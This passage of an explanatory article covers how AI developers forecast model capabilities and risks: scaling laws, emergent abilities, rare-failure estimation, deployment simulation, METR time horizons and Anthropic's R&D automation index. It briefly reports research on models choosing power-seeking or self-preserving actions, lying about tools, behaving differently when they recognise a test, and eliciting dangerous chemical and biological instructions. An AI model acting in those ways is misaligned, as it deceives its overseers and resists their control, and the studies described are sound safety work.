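Better methods may improve these predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the intermediate step and fits accuracy directly to training compute. Its formula described the results of 130 experiments on twelve common tests, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores on 66 tasks from its earlier ones. Its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. All three researchers who wrote the discouraging 2025 analysis also worked on this study, so they evidently think the problem is solvable.

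A developer's next model also usually differs from its last in more than size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mixture of data have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if their sizes and designs differ. If the mixture changes, the developer has to measure the relationship between loss and abilities again. Even with the same mixture, some abilities don't improve steadily as the loss falls.

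### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

Many recent improvements come from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), which the formula for loss does not cover. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

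Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one that does (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). They modeled the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, as an S-shaped function of RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

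In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. When they continued training, the later scores followed the curve closely. A larger model gave a similar result when they extended its curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the estimated ceiling on the score varied by about plus or minus 0.02.

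Developers can use the curves to choose a training method. Changing the numerical precision of one part of the model raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Small batches of problems sometimes looked better early in a run but led to a lower ceiling, so a developer who compared methods after a short trial could pick the wrong one. The developer can see this from the fitted curve before paying for the full run.

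But this forecast is much easier than the one for GPT-4. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of two or three within a single run, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 1,000 to a model that did not yet exist. An S-shaped curve also flattens toward the end. For example, if a hypothetical curve starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1, the pass rate is 53% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% at 100,000. A forecast of no improvement between those two points would be wrong by only three percentage points. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so they are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

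A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Coding and planning matter a great deal for agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer), which Khatri and colleagues had left to future work.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how pretraining relates to the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows it. A model's loss after pretraining strongly predicted its score after a given amount of RL, but was less predictive of its score just before RL began. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster during RL. A developer might eventually use small runs to forecast the combined result of both stages, but the study used a simplified curve that applies only while a model is still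 well below the highest score it can reach.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

A smooth fall in average loss can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. One of their examples is OpenAI's GPT-3 adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. Someone who had seen only the smaller versions would have had no reason to expect such an improvement.

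*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In one case, GPT-3's developers drew the wrong conclusion from a flat trend. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and PaLM did better than chance.

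*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. The usual score for addition gives no credit unless every digit is right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right 0.8% of the time. If it gets each digit right 53% of the time, that rises to 8%, and at 95% per digit it rises to 81%. These per-digit rates are invented, but they produce nearly the same jump as GPT-3's without any sudden change in the underlying skill. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that when the three researchers gave partial credit, the models' addition improved gradually and predictably.

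Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation the year before others challenged them on it. They checked six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved with model size even among small models whose accuracy was no better than chance. But they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply. They also pointed to jumps on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, so all-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't be the whole explanation.

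Chance also affects whether and when a model learns a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined small public models that researchers had trained ten times at each size, changing only the random starting point. Some of the smallest models learned to continue a repeated sequence, and others never did. At 160 million parameters, all ten learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned such skills earlier on average. A developer who sees no sign of an ability in one small model may just have had an unlucky run, so a sensible forecast would give a probability that the ability appears by a certain size.

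Researchers have also tried to make an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, so they can study it there. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), researchers gave models extra training on a task, using different amounts of data, and measured how the amount changed the point at which the ability appeared. They then extrapolated to almost no extra data to estimate when a model without the extra training would acquire the ability.

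Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the famous examples, which is encouraging because forecasters can extrapolate gradual improvement. But all of these methods need a test for the ability. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people can ask a language model for almost anything, so its developer may not learn about some abilities until a user tries them. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that they could get the model to discuss any subject. Google's internal market had the same weakness before ChatGPT, because people could bet only on questions that someone had written.

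### Trends that reverse

On some tasks, larger models do worse. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected eleven such tasks. In one, called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. When a foolish bet paid off, larger models were more likely to call it a good decision. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed this trend. A forecaster who had extended the trend from earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly.

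*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell as models grew, then recovered once they were large enough. Adding one solved example to the prompt changed the trends, so that performance on every task was either U-shaped or flat.

A reasoning model's performance also depends on how long its developer lets it think before answering. Longer thinking usually helps, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructs tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy. A forecast of a reasoning model's performance therefore has to specify how long the model will think as well as how its developer will train it.

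### Rare failures after release

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly, but only on a small scale. A safety test may contain a few thousand queries, while the public sends billions a day. If a dangerous answer appears once in a million queries, the test will probably miss it, even though users will receive it thousands of times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate these failures in advance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses once might produce a harmful answer on another attempt. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They learn more from this probability than from a pass or fail result, since two queries can both look safe when one is a thousand times more likely to cause a failure.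 For a specific answer, they can calculate it from the model's word-by-word probabilities without waiting for the answer to appear.

They then look at the most dangerous queries in the test. In an invented example with 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^6, and the riskiest 0.1% of at least 1 in 10^4. Making the group ten times smaller cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives reasons to expect this pattern to continue. The exponent would fall to about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, a far higher rate than any in the test. The real method fits a line to the ten highest scores, after taking logarithms twice.

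Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, with small samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were that close.

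A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was larger, at about a factor of 50, so some of the forecasts must have been very far off. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecasts missed by less than two percentage points on average. They were too low only 34% of the time, and overestimating a risk is safer than underestimating it. A simpler statistical method that modeled all the queries, rather than just the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

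Those results mostly concerned one exact harmful answer per substance, but a model could express the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, and forecast the highest chance that any one set would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most needed when no instructions in the small test led to the bad choice more than half the time, and in those cases the average error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method. The questions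 were multiple-choice, and a model might act differently when it is doing a real job.

A developer also has to consider the combined risk from many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and again did better than the simpler method.

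The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. In one of their experiments, the forecasts became more exaggerated the further they extrapolated. They also assumed that the public would send the same kinds of queries as the test contained, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find uses that nobody tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) makes the same criticism and suggests training the model so that its worst failures in a small test better predict its worst failures in a large one.

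Another approach makes the failures easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then estimates how often the original model would give those answers by correcting for how much likelier the change made them. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test. That is a bigger concern for an agent with access to real computers than for a chatbot that only writes text.

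### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make the test more like real use. In a method it calls Deployment Simulation, it takes past conversations with its models, has a new model write new replies, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behavior, such as lying about its tools.

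*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that ordinary safety tests often look like tests, and a model that recognizes one may behave differently. Replayed conversations gave GPT-5.4 fewer signs that it was being tested.

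Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they may be able to make similar predictions from public ones. OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. Because the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, this is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but too imprecise for a developer that wants to know whether a serious failure will happen ten times a month or a hundred.

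Agents are the hardest to simulate. A chatbot's next reply depends mostly on the text so far, which OpenAI can replay. An agent's next action also depends on the files it finds and how other programs and websites respond. If the new model does something the old one didn't, the records don't contain what would have happened next, so the developer has to invent a realistic response.

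## How do developers measure the pace of AI progress and project it forward?

Scaling laws and simulated conversations help a developer predict its own next model. Developers also want to know how fast the whole field is improving, because that affects how long they have to prepare safeguards and what their competitors may have in two years. OpenAI first measured the computing power that goes into AI systems. METR, an independent nonprofit that tests AI models, later measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Anthropic now measures how much of its own research AI models do. Anyone can project these trends forward, but the results vary a great deal with the choice of data, and the companies often do the measuring themselves.

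### Compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how many arithmetic operations researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. In the largest training runs, this number had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold each year. It grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. It would have grown only sevenfold if it had followed Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years.

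OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the speed at which it assumed the chips ran, about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. Compute was growing so fast that an error of that size equals less than six months of growth.

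The trend could not have lasted long. OpenAI estimated that hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If a run needed $5 million of hardware in 2018 and compute kept growing tenfold each year, a single run would need $1 trillion of hardware within about six years, even if chips halved in price every two years. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually slow the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years.

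The growth in compute that OpenAI measured seems to have slowed almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a note from 2021, found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth later resumed, and data on more systems from 2012 to 2022 give a doubling time of about 5.7 months. Over five years, compute grows about 1,500-fold at that rate and 200,000-fold at OpenAI's. One reason for the gap may be that OpenAI chose systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and its chart happened to end with some game-playing programs that used especially large amounts.

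### Efficiency

AI also progresses when researchers find ways to get the same result with less compute. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, published in 2020 by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, tried to measure this by finding the least compute that any later model needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Seven years after AlexNet, matching it took 44 times less compute, which means the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computing 11 times cheaper over the same period. The two gains multiply, so matching AlexNet would have become about 480 times cheaper.

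Hernandez and Brown found faster improvement over shorter periods. After three years, translation from English to French took 61 times less compute. After three months, OpenAI needed five times less compute to surpass its own program for the video game Dota 2, which had beaten the world champions. A new ability often takes a lot of compute at first, and the amount needed then falls quickly, so these examples may not be a good guide to the long-term rate. The method also can't measure progress on something no earlier system could do, since there is no earlier amount of compute to compare with.

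They declined to predict whether the trend would continue. They wrote that a credible forecast was "a substantial enterprise" and that they would rather not attempt one than do it badly.

Hernandez worked on both studies as a member of OpenAI's Foresight team, which studied long-term trends in machine learning to inform decisions. He had previously been a data scientist at Twitch and had advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on calibration training and on attaching forecasts to its grants. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reports that he preferred measurement because he thought one of the most reliable ways to forecast was to extend a line and ask what might stop it. He also found superforecasters' judgment compelling, but thought most people wanted something easier to understand when setting their expectations about the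 future.

He didn't think the measurements were very good, since none measures AI progress as directly as a company can count its revenue and costs. He advised deciding in advance what would change your mind, for example by describing what slow progress would look like in five years. *AI and compute* didn't include such a description, which made it easy to keep citing the 3.4-month figure after the trend had changed.

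### The AI Index and the case for public monitoring

Jack Clark, who led policy work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wanted governments to have this kind of information too. He served on the steering committee of the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI research, performance, investment and regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Academics run the Index independently of the AI companies and publish trends for others to interpret.

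*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argues that governments should do much of the measuring themselves, and do it continuously instead of through occasional studies. In 2018, for example, the Gender Shades project found that commercial facial-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A government could keep running such tests to see whether the systems improve or get worse.

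Whittlestone and Clark also thought monitoring could give early warning. Technologies usually spend years in research before they affect the public, so officials who had followed scores on ImageNet could have started preparing for facial recognition before companies sold it widely. They suggested that governments also track compute, datasets and funding, because these inputs may increase before results improve. They cited scaling laws as evidence that some progress is predictable.

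They warned that if governments didn't act, companies would pay for measurement that suited their own commercial interests. Five years later, Clark's company, Anthropic, publishes some of the most detailed measures available. The proposal would not have produced these measures, because it recommended that governments test products anyone could buy rather than seek privileged access to company information. An official who tests Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through a subscription can't find out how much of the company's research it does.

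### METR's time horizon

Compute and efficiency describe what goes into a model, and scores on any one test stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR instead uses a measure that has no upper limit in principle. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and has skilled people do them to find out how long they take. Some take a minute and others take many hours. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time:

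P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and k controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is eight hours, and the curve predicts that it will complete about a third of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate would have to keep tasks to about two hours. The horizon is measured in the time a person would take, and the model itself may take much less.

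Task lengths are usually based on how long the work takes people who are new to it. An engineer who already knows the code might finish an "eight-hour" task in an afternoon, so a model may be less useful to that engineer than its time horizon suggests.

AI companies often cite this measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. It gives three Claude models as examples: Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. These figures imply that the doubling time rose from 2.7 months in the first year to 4 months in the second, but this slowdown depends largely on the estimate for Sonnet 3.7. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives that model only 60 minutes,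 which makes the doubling times 3.1 and 3.3 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

Such differences become very large over two years:

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | What a 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | About 130 hours, or 3 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64 times | About 770 hours, or 19 working weeks |
| 89 days | 295 times | About 3,500 hours, or 88 working weeks |

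A developer would plan its safeguards very differently in the first case and the third. But Anthropic's main projection, that AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks, could come true even without the acceleration Anthropic describes. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about two and a half working weeks by December 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and more than 13 if it doubled every four.

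METR is also running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the curve then extends beyond the data. In an invented example, a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and seven of the ten longest tasks, which take 16 hours. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 141 hours. If the model completes six of the ten instead of seven, the estimate drops to 28 hours. By comparison, METR's March 2026 correction to its method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to less than six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

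Longer tasks would solve this, but each one requires weeks of paid work by skilled people, and the models may improve faster than METR can add tasks. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for any of the leading models released between July and early October 2026, so the measure that developers most often extrapolate has no precise recent value.

Anthropic has also estimated task horizons from real Claude usage, as part of its research on AI and the economy. This avoids the need to write test tasks. But users choose their own tasks and may avoid long ones they expect Claude to fail, so the results are not directly comparable with METR's.

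### How much faster do researchers work?

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up when models do more of the research, so Anthropic published several measures of what Claude contributes inside the company. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of that code. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the amount of code doesn't measure its quality.

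In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and noted METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

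METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on opinions of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, which based its judgment about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. A survey of 130 people is better than one of 16, but a larger sample doesn't correct errors that all the respondents share.

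Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, doubts the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. Redwood points out that people may use AI for low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic tried to rule this out by asking staff about projects they would have worked on anyway, though it is hard to imagine months of work without a tool one uses all day. Redwood also argues that a credible measurement would be unusually valuable because it would change the forecasts of people on both sides.

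Tests with a fixed goal are more objective. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect real training to become 52 times faster.

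Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

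The researchers had picked moments when the person had made a poor choice, so a model could win without having good judgment. In another 127 cases, where the person's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with those success rates would win 42% overall. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, although a Claude judge might also prefer newer Claudes' suggestions.

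### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic combined evidence about many kinds of work into a single figure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The index rates research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, developed the scale. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

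Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that only a system at AL5 would identify the problem itself and then develop, test and deploy a solution, so "leading" does not mean that Claude decided what Anthropic should study.

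Anthropic calls the index a prototype. The company compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The records may exaggerate Claude's role if staff write about impressive results more often than about the corrections they made. They could also understate it if staff don't mention routine tasks.

A task counts toward the index only once it crosses the line between AL3 and AL4, so steady improvement can move many tasks across in a short time. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore also doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times better. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing test scores have the same problem. This makes the index hard to extrapolate. Another rise of 25 points in six months would bring it to about 51% in February 2027. But if the tasks' distances from the line follow a bell curve and Claude keeps improving at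 the same rate, it would reach about 85%. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is better.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index, with outsiders to validate it. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to an employee's, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then check how often the two sets of ratings agree. OpenAI claims, based on its own measurements, to have built an automated "research intern", but readers can't compare that claim with Anthropic's 26% until both companies use the same scale.

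### Has progress actually sped up?

Automating research tasks speeds up overall progress by less than it speeds up the tasks themselves. If half of a project consists of waiting for training runs, making the other half four times faster makes the whole project only 1.6 times faster. Anthropic has a similar bottleneck, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

Anthropic tests whether the pace of AI progress has doubled and stayed at the faster rate in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. One way to test this is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Forecasters check whether the best score is rising twice as fast as before.

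Mythos Preview looked like a possible break in the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyzes the jump in Anthropic's own version of the index and gives reasons for caution. Mythos was probably larger than Anthropic's previous models, so some of the jump may have come from a one-time increase in compute. Anthropic may also have optimized its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally.

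A test for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress has to cover a long enough period to avoid mistaking the jump from one large model for a permanent change, but a longer test also gives a later warning. Suppose a developer makes eight months of normal progress in two months, then returns to the old pace. Over the whole year, it makes 18 months of progress, which is 1.5 times the usual rate. Over two years, the average falls to 1.25 times.

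Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, disputes that there has been a break. He converted Mythos's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that his conversion contained errors, because it gave an older model a different score from Epoch's. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, Naam extended his argument to OpenAI, saying that its models' performance on real research tasks has been flat. That does not contradict the claim that AI does more of the work at Anthropic, because a company can automate a quarter of its research without getting much better results.

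Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reaches a similar conclusion from several indicators, including benchmarks, revenue and the price of compute. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Epoch's more recent data support him so far. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Doubling the 14-point pace would mean about 28 points a year. Epoch thinks progress sped up in early 2024, but models did far less of the research then, so automation is unlikely to be the main cause.

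### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, to share what the company learns about the effects of powerful AI. The Institute brings together the teams that test Claude's most dangerous abilities, study how people use it and track its economic effects. Anthropic said the Institute was also working on forecasting AI progress. In the announcement, the company predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years but did not specify what would count as such progress.

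The Institute's main publication on the subject is *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro. It describes three possible futures: the trends stall, AI does most of the development while people set its direction, or AI systems build their own successors. Favaro and Clark consider a stall unlikely and think the evidence points toward the second future, but they give no probabilities and no dates for judging which future has arrived, so nobody could calculate a Brier score for their predictions. The Institute could easily publish forecasts that people can score, such as the chance that the automation index will pass 50% by a given month, but the forecasting effort does not appear to have released any.

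It is unclear whether OpenAI still has a Foresight team or has replaced it with something similar. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, doesn't seem to have publicized a comparable team, though both companies may well forecast progress privately.

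## What have developers asked outside forecasters, and did the answers matter?

A developer can also ask people outside the company for forecasts. Outsiders have no project to defend, and the developer can choose people with good records, but outsiders know less about its plans than its staff do. Few developers have said publicly that they did this. OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 would affect competition between AI companies. The forecasters expected an extra six months' delay to help, but OpenAI launched without it. Google DeepMind has commissioned forecasts about dangerous abilities. Nonprofits have produced some of the most detailed public forecasts of AI's dangers, and no developer appears to have commissioned them.

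A commissioned forecast is most useful when a decision depends on it, the developer publishes the numbers, and someone can score them later. An unpublished forecast can still influence a decision, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it did.

### GPT-4 and the risk of a race

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI says it feared "acceleration risk", meaning that releasing powerful models would push developers into a race, lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI gives this as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

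OpenAI also wanted to know how the launch itself would affect this risk. It recruited forecasters to predict how changing the timing, the publicity or the way it sold the model would affect certain concrete indicators of acceleration. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or launched GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with the acceleration forecasting.

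Waiting another six months from March would have moved the launch to September 2023. OpenAI doesn't explain why it didn't wait. On publicity, it says it learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has a limited effect when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use. This probably refers to ChatGPT, which became hugely popular even though OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a low-key "research preview".

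The forecasts may have influenced OpenAI in ways it didn't describe, for example by lengthening the six months of safety work or changing how the company sold GPT-4. But the system card doesn't attribute either to the forecasters, and it doesn't report their views on commercial terms, although OpenAI had asked for them.

Launching in March was arguably reasonable anyway. ChatGPT had already alarmed Google's executives, so delaying GPT-4 would probably have done less to prevent a race than it would have a few months earlier. If the forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, their answers were out of date by March, though OpenAI could have asked them again. The card doesn't include this argument for launching or the date of the forecasters' answers.

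It's hard to judge the decision because OpenAI published only the direction of the forecasts. The card leaves out the probabilities, the list of indicators and the number of forecasters. By contrast, OpenAI names and thanks the outside experts who tested the model and describes some of their tests in detail.

The missing numbers matter for judging OpenAI's decision not to delay the launch. Suppose one indicator was whether a rival would release an equally capable model by March 2024, and the forecasters gave this a 60% chance after a March launch and 55% after a September launch. OpenAI could reasonably decide that a five-point reduction wasn't worth six months without the product. If the second figure had been 25%, the decision would have been much harder to justify. Both of these invented results are consistent with the card.

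Even if OpenAI had published everything, people could have scored only the forecasts for a March launch. The forecasts were conditional, meaning the probabilities depended on a decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened after a September launch.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week after GPT-4 came out, and in April it announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. These moves look like the race OpenAI said it feared, but Google was probably responding mostly to ChatGPT, since it had announced Bard in February, before GPT-4's release. A published list of indicators, with a probability for each, would at least have shown whether competition became more intense than the forecasters expected.

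OpenAI may have withheld the forecasts before the launch to keep its plans from competitors, but that reason no longer applied afterward. It called its method "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates, but it does not appear to have published any since.

A related assessment of GPT-4's international effects has similar gaps, as it gives no probabilities or dates. OpenAI thought the model would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed things that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export control agreements and scientists passing on unwritten know-how.

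The system card also quotes a promise in OpenAI's Charter that depends on a forecast. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". An OpenAI employee estimating that chance might be reluctant to conclude that a rival had passed 50%. Outside forecasters could also make the estimate, but the card doesn't specify who would.

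GPT-4 is therefore the clearest example of a developer asking forecasters about a real decision, but outsiders can learn little from it because the company kept the answers private.

### Forecasting dangerous abilities

Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The paper introduced tests of a model's ability to persuade and deceive, hack, spread copies of itself, and reason about its own situation. The company ran the tests on its Gemini models.

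A forecast about a test is easier to settle than one about a race between companies, because the developer can run the test again on a later model. But it has to keep the test unchanged and publish the results. DeepMind does not appear to have published a score for its forecasters. The forecasts were also part of a research paper rather than a plan for a particular launch, so they had no obvious decision to change.

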